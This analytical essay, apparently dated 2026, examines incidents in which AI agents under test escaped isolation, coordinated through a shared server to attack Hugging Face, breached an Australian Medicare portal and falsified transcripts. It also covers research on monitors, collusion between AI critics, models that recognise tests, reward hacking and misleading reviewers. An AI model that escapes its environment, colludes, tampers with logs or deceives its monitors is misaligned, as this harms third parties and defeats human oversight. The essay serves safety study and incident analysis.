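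### Isolation that somebody has tried to break

In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes that investigators knew about but left the shared server in place, so the agents found another route through it. OpenAI removed the server from that research environment only after the attack. Verified isolation addresses this failure by having a separate team try to escape the test environment before a test starts and again after any change, using models at least as capable as those in the test.

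OpenAI has adopted part of this. It is using its own models to attack its research environments to look for gaps, and it now puts two independent layers of network control around high-risk work, so if one fails, the other should still hold. Independent layers are more convincing than a second control that runs on the same server or relies on the same login.

Isolation matters most when a company has removed other protections. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and tools used in its products. OpenAI had a good reason to test without these, since a model that holds back may look weaker than it is. But that one decision removed several safeguards at once, much as schedule pressure does in the calculation above.

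Anthropic also had this problem. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the models breached the organizations during misconfigured evaluations, with the first breach in April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months later. A configuration mistake is a simpler failure than the one at OpenAI, and a check before the test might have caught it. The same check makes sense when a contractor runs a test, because the company and the contractor may each assume the other has confirmed the targets aren't real.

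There is little evidence yet that the new isolation works. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach the week before, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An agent had apparently reached a real government system about a month after OpenAI published its plan, even though OpenAI was keeping many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard.

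### Monitoring work that customers never see

Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A prototype can do as much damage as a released model if it gets out, and it may have had less safety training, though a product team might reasonably pay less attention to it.

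OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to all work in which a model can use tools. A second AI system reads the reasoning the model writes as it works, along with its actions, and alerts staff to signs of deception or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

More monitoring would have helped, but better use of existing information would have gained far more time. The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the attack began, and the internal team had noticed the agents' behaviour more than six weeks before the attack. Extra alerts wouldn't have solved the problem if staff had treated them like the earlier ones.

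Some direct evidence comes from a monitor for models that OpenAI's staff use internally. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about these cases. A harder test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers hadn't seen and let someone else judge how serious the misses were.

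Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that no tampering attempt it observed altered the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records or different kinds of tampering, but the discrepancy is worth resolving because an agent that can change the record a monitor reads could defeat the monitor, the on-call team and any later investigation. A company can reduce that risk by keeping a second record that the agent cannot access.

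### The authority to stop a test

OpenAI missed a clear chance to recover on 27 June. Responders had traced the suspicious activity to a particular test, and the company could have stopped that test with little disruption compared with what followed. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

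The staff might have reached their decision after a series of false alarms. Suppose that stopping a test costs $200,000 in lost time, that one alert in 50 is the start of a real breach, and that a breach costs $20 million. The expected cost of ignoring an alert is 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000, which is twice the cost of stopping, so the company should stop the test every time. But an employee who follows this policy will stop the test for a false alarm 49 times out of 50. After a few of these, colleagues may start to complain and the employee may start to wait for stronger evidence, which would change the company's standard without anyone deciding to change it.

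A written rule can protect the employee. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the responding teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, so nobody has to prove there is danger in order to stop. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

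The procedure is well designed, since it shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue. Experience on aircraft carriers suggests that people will use such authority if their superiors support them when they turn out to be wrong. The weak point is the word "conclusively", because a team under pressure might decide that a familiar explanation is conclusive enough. In June, responders could already explain the alert as coming from a hacking test. A stricter rule would require a pause whenever a test affects anything outside its own environment, even if staff know why.

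Someone also has to be able to carry out a decision to shut down a test. OpenAI blocked the hacking test across the company on 20 July, but it took until 23 July to report that all work with that family of models had been shut down, and staff found another copy on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once. A company could check such tools with unannounced drills and record how long each shutdown takes.

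### Slow disclosure and the Medicare portal

In June, another of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. It obtained non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The assumption that a model under test would stay within the limits of its task had failed again, this time on a task that had nothing to do with hacking.

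Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

- **19 June to 12 August:** nobody reports the breach for up to 54 days, until OpenAI records it after reviewing billions of past runs.
- **12 August to 10 September:** OpenAI takes at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
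- **10 to 19 September:** the news takes nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The three periods add up to 92 days, and OpenAI was responsible for most of that time. It sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency then spent several days confirming the problem before taking the portal offline on 15 September. It initially rated the impact as low, which may partly explain why ministers heard so late.

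OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the government might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical people.

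Waiting to understand a breach fully before reporting it delays the people who could limit the damage. They can start checking their own systems with only partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to report a breach even when it doesn't fully understand it, and that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025.

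A deadline would make that promise easier to check, but its usefulness depends heavily on when the clock starts. One of the released emails cites news reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Under such a policy, a company can meet every deadline and still be slow, because it decides when an incident is ready. The clock should start when staff first have good reason to suspect that an agent has affected someone else's system. On that basis, OpenAI would have had to warn the Australian government by mid-August at the latest.

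The case in New South Wales suggests that notification has improved. OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, compared with at least 29 days for the Medicare breach. The company credited real-time monitoring, which removes the wait for a later review. The case shows that a 48-hour deadline is practical, but one case can't show that OpenAI will be equally quick when the news could delay a release.

Companies also need to report near misses, because these are more common than disasters and less embarrassing to discuss. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May was a near miss. If other developers had known about it, they could have checked their own shared servers about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers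 defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

A company may hesitate to report a problem if the report could lead to a fine. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the final report of an Australian parliamentary committee, which proposed a protection for companies that must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of those disclosures, but they could still investigate independently. American aviation has a similar scheme for individuals. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. People have filed more than a million reports, which is good evidence that protection encourages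 reporting, although it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

### When staff warn about a deadline

The most direct evidence of schedule pressure comes from two OpenAI employees. Months before the attack, they emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees, the company added no new security measures. *The New York Times* saw messages about this and published the story on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of it.

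This resembles the argument between A and B in Karnofsky's failure story, in which the answer to every safety request is that competitors would get ahead. The release date may also be a shared cause, because it could have discouraged better monitoring, a pause in June and a longer review in July. The published account doesn't prove that it did all three, since it includes what executives said about monitoring but not what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

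The employees did reach the executives, so a channel for complaints wouldn't have been enough. The booster engineers before the *Challenger* launch also made their case and lost. Neither group could appeal to someone who had the power to delay the work and no responsibility for the schedule. At an AI company, a safety committee of the board could fill this role. It would have to answer each serious warning in writing by a set date and, if it rejected the warning, give a reason that staff could check later.

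Employees also need protection when they raise concerns. Former AI company staff told a British parliamentary committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage people from doing so, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in British safeguards. An employee whose shares could be worth millions takes a large personal risk by reporting a problem, even if no manager threatens them. A company can reduce that risk by promising in the employment contract that a safety report will never affect an employee's shares.

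### Making the case before a run starts

When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, the staff involved seem to have asked whether they had fixed the known problems. Making a safety case is harder, because the company has to show why the activity is safe and can't rely on having no known reason to stop. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, an idea from older safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context.

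For the July tests, the main claim might have been that no agent could affect a system outside the test. The company would have had to support three further claims:

- **Isolation:** a separate team used the same models to try to get out, and failed.
- **Detection:** if an agent did get out, a monitor that doesn't depend on the shared server would alert staff within minutes.
- **Response:** staff had recently practised stopping the whole test and knew how long it took.

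The company would have found it difficult to leave the message board out of such a document. A reviewer reading about the isolation would have asked how agents in separate environments had communicated, and whether they could do it again. The company might still have answered wrongly, but the leaders who approved the restart would have known about the problem.

A large training run needs a safety case for the same reason. The run can last for months, and the model becomes more capable during it, so evidence from the first week may be out of date by the last. The case should name the results that would make it invalid, such as an agent getting online or a sharp rise in cheating. According to OpenAI's later analysis, both happened during the training of the model behind the attack. If staff had agreed beforehand that either result would stop the run, they wouldn't have had to persuade anyone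 to stop it while a release was pending.

Safety cases can also become a formality. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. This was an example of normalised deviance, and an AI company could make the same mistake by citing hundreds of earlier tests that caused no known harm. Some of those tests may have caused harm that nobody has found yet, since OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only from a later review.

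The best defence is probably a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the safety case and who can refuse approval. Without one, schedule pressure can defeat the safety case as it can other safeguards, because the team that wants to start the run also writes the argument for starting it.

### Were these just engineering errors?

A simpler account of 2026 is that companies made engineering errors with a new technology, then found and fixed them. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. Its models were unusually persistent, they received messages from other agents, and some of their tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also exploited previously unknown faults in another company's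 software.

OpenAI's response also supports this reading. The company published a detailed report about six weeks after the attack, let outside investigators in and changed its procedures. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake and said the company had moved 25% of its product engineers to security work. He argues that some risks only appear when a system is used in the real world. That is true of much engineering, and Perrow and Vaughan don't offer a way to predict which fault will appear next.

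Hindsight unfairly favours the organisational reading, because anyone who knows how the story ends can pick out the alert on 27 June and ask why staff ignored it. Their decision would look reasonable if they had dealt with 400 similar alerts that year and all had come to nothing, but much worse if they had dealt with only five.

But the outlier explanation accounts for only part of what happened. The Medicare breach involved a research task, not the hacking test with its impossible problems. Anthropic's models also breached real organisations. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, although many of these may have been minor. A rare combination of circumstances also doesn't explain why tests resumed after staff had found agents in control of a server.

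California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the organisational view further in a lawsuit. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment and that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Altman rejects this account. The allegations are unproven, and a prosecutor has reason to present a series of mistakes as a pattern.

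Some facts would help to decide between the two readings, because each leads us to expect something different.

| Question | If these were engineering errors | If the organisation was the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the June test continue? | The evidence looked harmless to anyone competent | Staff had grown used to such signs, or didn't want to delay a release |
| How did staff treat earlier alerts? | They stopped tests when the evidence was strong | They needed stronger evidence each time |
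| What happens after the fixes? | New breaches are rare and have unrelated causes | Breaches appear in other kinds of work, after similar warnings |
| When do staff use the 30-minute rule? | Equally often at all times | Less often as a release approaches |

The published investigations contain little about the first two questions. METR spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside its scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says no redaction affected its conclusions except where noted. METR also says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Messages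 from 27 June and the log of earlier alerts would be more informative than another analysis of the agents, and the lawsuit might make them public.

For the third question, investigators would need a complete list of incidents. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If that is right, outsiders have seen about a third of the cases and can't tell whether the rest were trivial. A raw count could also mislead, since better monitoring will find more incidents even if fewer occur. Investigators should compare the number of serious breaches per million test runs and check how many followed an earlier warning.

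On present evidence, engineering errors explain fairly well how the agents first got out, but organisational failure better explains why OpenAI took so long to stop them and to tell the Australian government. A nearcaster can combine both in a scenario in which the company fixes each fault within days, sincerely believes it has solved the problem, and restarts the test before anyone asks why the last three warnings changed so little.

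## Alignment work when a developer has only months

A company that stops a dangerous test gains time, but its next model will be no safer unless someone uses that time well. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) sets out what Magma could do with its 6 to 24 months. Karnofsky wants it to build systems that can help with defence and further alignment research, and that are very unlikely to attempt a takeover while doing so. He doesn't expect these systems to be perfectly aligned.

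Ideally, these systems would pursue what people would want if they fully understood the situation. But people don't know what that is, so trainers can't easily reward it. Honesty and corrigibility, which means letting people alter the system or shut it down, may be easier to train. Karnofsky also wants legibility, meaning that a system helps people follow its reasoning. Suppose Magma asks for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as any existing one. A legible system teaches engineers enough to design the panel themselves, while an illegible one produces a list of instructions for factory workers and code that nobody understands, and adds that its instructions have always worked before.

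Magma may not be able to do all of this. Lifland and Siegmann point out that making a system 100 times less capable to make it twice as legible would not be worth it for a company that needs the system's help.

### Rewarding the right behaviour

By default, training rewards whatever looks good to a supervisor, which may be a person, an automatic scoring system or both. For example, an AI might write a program that secretly tampers with the test software to make the program seem better than it is. If the supervisor misses this, training rewards the tampering, and the AI learns to look for similar tricks. Accurate reinforcement means catching such tampering before rewarding the work.

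Magma could split a long program into pieces small enough for a supervisor to judge reliably. It could also spend far more effort on each judgement, which is practical if the system learns from only a few examples. Or it could reward plans that make sense to people, regardless of how they turn out. A system trained this way has less to gain from interfering with the outside world, because its reward depends only on whether people approve of the plan.

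Lifland doubts that the last method will work for very capable systems. Such systems could write plans that look good but aren't, and much skill depends on intuitions that are very hard to break into steps. He thinks even a million chess players rated 1500 couldn't combine their efforts to beat one rated 2800.

Supervisors will still miss some deception, so Karnofsky suggests especially heavy penalties for the kinds that are hardest to detect. He thinks even a small increase in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less attractive. Lifland and Siegmann aren't convinced, and some invented scores show why. Suppose honest work earns a system 1 point and undetected deception earns 2, but the system pays a penalty instead whenever supervisors think they have caught it deceiving them. If *d* is the chance that they catch real deception and *f* is the chance that they wrongly punish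 honest work, the average scores are:

deception: 2 × (1 − *d*) − *d* × penalty

honest work: 1 × (1 − *f*) − *f* × penalty

| Deception caught (*d*) | Honest work punished (*f*) | Penalty at which honesty starts to pay | Average score for honest work at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 1% | 23 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 4% | 94 | −2.8 |
| 5% | 5% | No penalty is enough | – |

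A low detection rate can still deter deception, but only if the false alarm rate is much lower. When the two rates are equal, a heavier penalty hurts honest work as much as deception. In the third row, a system does better by working honestly than by deceiving, but better still by refusing to work.

Supervisors also need to know their detection rate. If they think they catch half of all deception but catch only 5%, they will set the penalty far too low. And the calculation assumes that the system cares about its score, which training may not ensure.

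### Rehearsing temptation

A system in training never has a real opportunity to take over, so its good behaviour may not last once it has one. Karnofsky compares this to *King Lear*, in which Lear gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him and learns what they are really like only after he has given up power. Adversarial training is meant to expose bad behaviour earlier, by inventing situations that tempt the system to misbehave and penalising it when it does.

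AI companies have some advantages over Lear, since they control everything the system sees and can try thousands of versions. Karnofsky imagines five rounds of this, each concentrating on the worst 1% of the cases from the round before. By the end, Magma would have dealt with situations that make up only 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, of those in training. He doesn't conclude that the risk in real use would be that low, because the real world offers opportunities that training didn't include. A capable system might also work out that every earlier temptation was a test and that it now faces a real one.

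Researchers might improve adversarial training by simulating situations without having to produce them. For example, they might find out how a language model would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody has proved it. If they could also find out how a model would act given a real chance to escape onto the internet and overpower humanity, Karnofsky would worry mainly about vastly superintelligent systems. He is unsure how much adversarial training would help without such simulations.

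### Reading internal states

A company can see every number inside its own model, but it can't easily tell what the numbers mean. If researchers learned to read them, Magma could check its system directly for an intention to deceive. But rewarding the system for having honest-looking internal states might teach it to disguise them.

Karnofsky suggests the method may be more useful for testing than for training. If training has never penalised a system for its internal workings, the system has probably had no reason to hide anything there. Lifland and Siegmann describe a compromise in which Magma trains with one tool and holds back another that works as differently as possible. If the two tools start to give different results, the system may have learned only to satisfy the first.

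### AI systems that check each other

Karnofsky thinks a central part of Magma's plan should be to have AI systems look for faults in one another. An AI may be able to catch another AI in a lie without being smarter than people overall. It only needs the abilities that let the other AI fool people, and a similar system probably has those.

When one AI accuses another of deception, though, people have to decide which to believe. Lifland and Siegmann doubt that a debate between the two would settle the question. The original theoretical case for debate assumes that the judge reasons perfectly, and human debates don't reliably lead to the truth. Juries often reach the right verdict, but human witnesses may be less deceptive than an AI that cares only about winning.

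Lifland and Siegmann weren't encouraged by the experimental evidence either. In one study, AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries, but as far as they could tell, the study didn't show that people got better at telling good summaries from bad ones. Alignment research is much harder to judge than a summary. Karnofsky points out that if people at Magma do get overwhelmed by arguments they can't settle, that is at least good evidence of a serious problem.

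The systems might also collude. A critic could notice that a plan would put AI in charge and that the AI in charge would later reward it for keeping quiet. Whether the reward tempts the critic depends on what it wants. A system that wants the world to contain many paperclips might sacrifice itself so that a later system can make them, but one that wants to own the paperclips has less reason to sacrifice itself if Magma is going to replace it anyway.

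Karnofsky's main remedy is to vary the critics. Some could be larger than others or have access to different information. Magma could penalise some heavily for false alarms and others for missing a fault that somebody else found. He expects checks like these to help even if they partly fail, because colluding systems would probably still report some real security holes to avoid suspicion, though they might not report the most important ones.

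### Testing for bad news

Magma also has to find out whether these methods are working. Karnofsky suggests taking AI-written code that has already passed the normal checks and spending 100 times the usual effort examining it. If this turns up deception, he thinks Magma should conclude that its methods aren't good enough, look for better ones and warn other companies. In his failure story, developers just penalise the behaviour and carry on.

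He also suggests giving systems an incentive to misbehave. Magma could spend $10 million running a virtual world where the system has a chance to seize control. Magma would promise to shut everything down afterwards whatever happened, and not to penalise the system for taking over. A system that wanted control would have a good reason to seize it, because the alternative is to behave well and hope that some future AI rewards it for doing so. Lifland doubts that this would work on very advanced systems, and any system would have to believe the promise.

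Some of this work can't go much faster, even with many AI systems helping. AI systems might find and fix individual security holes quickly, but Karnofsky expects that developing a secure operating system could take much longer. Magma should start the slow jobs first. If its lead is only about two months, as public test scores in 2026 suggest, it needs to start them before the nearcast begins.

### Choosing research in advance

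In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research used Magma to decide what researchers should do before any company is in its position. He assumes that a company will reach that position and handle alignment as sensibly as it can, so he considers a project worth doing now if it would improve on what that company would do anyway. He sorts projects by why he expects them to make that improvement.

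| Why the research might help | Example |
|---|---|
| A company could use the result immediately | Training AI systems to criticise each other's work |
| It would work whatever AI turns out to be like | Theoretical work on alignment that avoids guesses about future systems |
| It produces a real example of the danger | Getting a model to do something close to plotting a takeover |
| It is cheap and looks relevant | Searching a model's internal states for signs of what it takes to be true |
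| It would be extremely useful if it worked | Learning to read and edit a model's internal states in general |

Shlegeris is particularly keen on real examples of misbehaving models, because they make low-effort research more useful. Researchers can try many fixes on such a model and keep those that work, instead of guessing how to fix a problem that nobody has seen. He expects this approach to become more promising as powerful AI gets closer, while theory and ambitious work on internal states will probably not be finished in time. As an analogy, he notes that neuroscience gives very little help to people who want to prevent human coups.

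Shlegeris's method assumes a sensible company, so it leaves out much of what went wrong at AI companies in 2026. He admits that this assumption could be a terrible mistake and that he might do more good by persuading companies to be reasonable. He guesses that the planning made his own research perhaps only twice as good as it would have been with almost no thought about the future. He later regretted presenting the plan so calmly, because he thought it would still leave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover.

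### How training has changed

In 2023, Karnofsky was reassured by leading models' "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", or training by reward, but some developers now use far more. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Later that year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its computing budget for training V3.2 after pretraining was more than 10% of the pretraining budget. Few companies publish such figures, but these two suggest that developers differ widely in how much computing they use after pretraining, relative to pretraining itself.

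When developers train a model with more reward, it becomes much more important that they reward the right behavior, though the extra reward doesn't necessarily give the model hidden ambitions. A system that works for hours before anyone scores the result has many opportunities to cheat, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating in the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Alignment training may also wear off if a company spends months afterward rewarding the model for success at other tasks.

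### Alignment research by AI systems

AI systems can now try out hundreds of the low-effort fixes that Shlegeris hoped for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, and shared its score with the others. The copies weren't allowed to train the small model to imitate Claude or any larger model.

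The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result a method closed, so raising a benchmark result from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The researchers then combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, rather than the 53% that an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

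Anthropic reports that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. Its top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark that the researchers had withheld from it. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger as well. This matters because Magma would want to test a fix on a cheap model before using it on an expensive one.

For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. Claude beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored Claude, because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. But Claude cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers cost $150 an hour. Giving Claude a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

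In a test closer to Magma's situation, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The comparison favours Sonnet, which was working directly to improve the audit score used to compare the two, and it covers only the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study.

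Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents also outperformed people in an earlier experiment on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. According to Anthropic, each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could send its ideas to a server and get a score back. Both experiments depended on such scores. No benchmark exists for a problem that nobody has noticed yet. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is dangerous where people can't reliably judge the results.

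The pace also depends on quick feedback. If a kind of misbehaviour appears only when a model works on its own for a week, trying 150 fixes, five at a time, would take 30 weeks. A company with a two-month lead could try only about 40. Chen and his co-authors worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability for this reason. They also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to at a real company.

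### Models that recognise tests

A good test result means less if the model detects that it is being tested. Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues studied this in 2025 by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Developers have released much more capable models since then.

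A model that gets better at recognising tests can look safer even if its behaviour hasn't improved. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.4% of them. If its successor behaves just as badly but recognises 95%, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% and may think the problem has shrunk by three-quarters. In their work on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any training method that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation. That helped only if they could measure recognition accurately.

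Monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less reliable too. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to show in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without revealing the intention. Karnofsky foresaw this problem with rewarding honest-looking internal states. A company under pressure to release a model could easily create the problem by accident, because penalising alarming thoughts would immediately make the monitoring results look better.

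### Is misalignment still bounded?

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak says his impression is that today's models distort their assigned tasks but don't secretly pursue goals of their own. If so, a worker and a monitor with different instructions have no shared goal to collude over, and a company can choose monitors at least as capable as the systems they watch.

Barak points out that current models are already very capable. One from OpenAI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. If capability alone produced scheming, a model that can follow a plan for that long might have shown some sign of it by now. Barak acknowledges that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. He wants companies to monitor models throughout training so they can catch scheming before the models become good at hiding it.

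The automated researchers offer a partial test, because Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 of their attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, Claude reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated the benchmarks, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). All of this served the assigned goal of getting a high score, so it fits Barak's description. The attempts to mislead the reviewer are still worrying, since a model can deceive its monitor without any larger ambition.

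Finding no hidden goals in 1,601 attempts doesn't show that they are absent. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,601, or about one in 530, even if the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a tenth of them, the rate could be one in 53. Opus 4.8 also both produced the research and judged whether it had cheated. If it had a hidden goal, the monitor might well have shared it, so the result relies partly on the assumption that Opus 4.8 has no hidden goal, which is the claim it seems to support.

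The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches also fit Barak's description fairly well, since the agents were working on their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face because their tasks were similar enough to give them a reason to help each other, and they didn't need a secret long-term goal. Bounded misalignment is therefore not enough to prevent collusion. A monitor's task must also give it nothing to gain from the worker's success.

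Even if current misalignment is bounded, it may not stay the same once each model helps to train the next. Barak thinks it will either grow or shrink, and is optimistic that companies can make it shrink with enough investment. Suppose a company replaces its model every six weeks. If misalignment grew by 10% each time, it would be 2.6 times as bad after ten replacements, or about 14 months. If it fell by 10% each time, about a third would be left. The difference between one model and the next would be too small for most tests to detect, so a company would have to keep its old tests and compare models over many generations.

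The evidence published in 2026 gives some support for using AI monitors, but not for relying on a single model as both worker and judge. A cheap way to strengthen this evidence would be to have another company's model read the same 1,601 transcripts. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they might share some blind spots, but they are less likely to share a hidden goal.

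## Failures between companies and governments, and the checks on them

A company that uses a rival's model to check its own model for hidden goals has to trust the rival with its transcripts. Many other safety measures depend on trust between companies, or between companies and governments. The underlying difficulty is deciding how and when to use powerful AI while unsure whether it is safe and what rivals will do. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem and works through it in a scenario with a hypothetical AI company, Magma, and a hypothetical monitoring agency, IAIA.

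### The deployment problem in three phases

The first phase lasts until Magma has a powerful system that it can trust. During this phase, Magma works on alignment, makes deals with rivals, and gives away whatever would make everyone safer, while IAIA spreads good safety practices among the leading projects.

The deals could range from a limited exchange of information to a merger. If a rival owned shares in Magma, it would profit from Magma's success and have less reason to try to get ahead of it.

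Magma and IAIA also have to decide what information to share and with whom. A reckless company that obtained Magma's model could deploy it almost at once, so Magma has to keep the model secret. But if Magma learned that a common training method produces deceptive systems, it would have reason to tell other developers, because even a reckless company might act on the warning. A lot of information is harder to classify, because an explanation of how to avoid misalignment may also reveal how to build powerful AI. Karnofsky would share some of it privately with cautious developers, but he leaves open how to identify them.

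The second phase begins when Magma has systems that are powerful and very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Magma deploys them widely, and because people see them as safe, they attract a lot of money and computing power. Magma then uses them to help build the next generation, so that safe systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. It also has to prevent misuse. Training a system to refuse dangerous requests may be fairly easy, but so is training it to stop refusing. Somebody also has to decide which requests to refuse, since research on clean energy could be relevant to weapons.

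If dangerous projects are catching up anyway, IAIA can ask governments to suppress them, by force if necessary. Karnofsky wants the people who make this request to already know the officials well, because a clumsy warning might convince a government to deploy its most advanced AI before its rivals do.

In the third phase, the main worry shifts from misalignment to people using AI to seize power. Karnofsky would by default leave the same governments in charge of the same populations and let the world as a whole decide what to improve, rather than ask Magma to design a better world order.

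### What survives bad faith

This plan depends on Karnofsky's premise that Magma and IAIA are good actors. He admits that they could trust each other less, in which case Magma might avoid measures that need IAIA's help and IAIA might treat Magma as an opponent. The last column of this table is an inference about what each measure would require under those conditions.

| Measure | Why it works in the scenario | What it needs if someone is dishonest |
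|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | The careful companies are easy to identify | An outside check on how careful each company is |
| Deals between companies | Each company keeps its word | Inspections, or shared ownership that makes cheating unprofitable |
| Advice from IAIA | Governments respect it | Legal powers, and a way to appeal |
| Suppressing a project | The project really is dangerous | Evidence that someone other than the accuser can examine |

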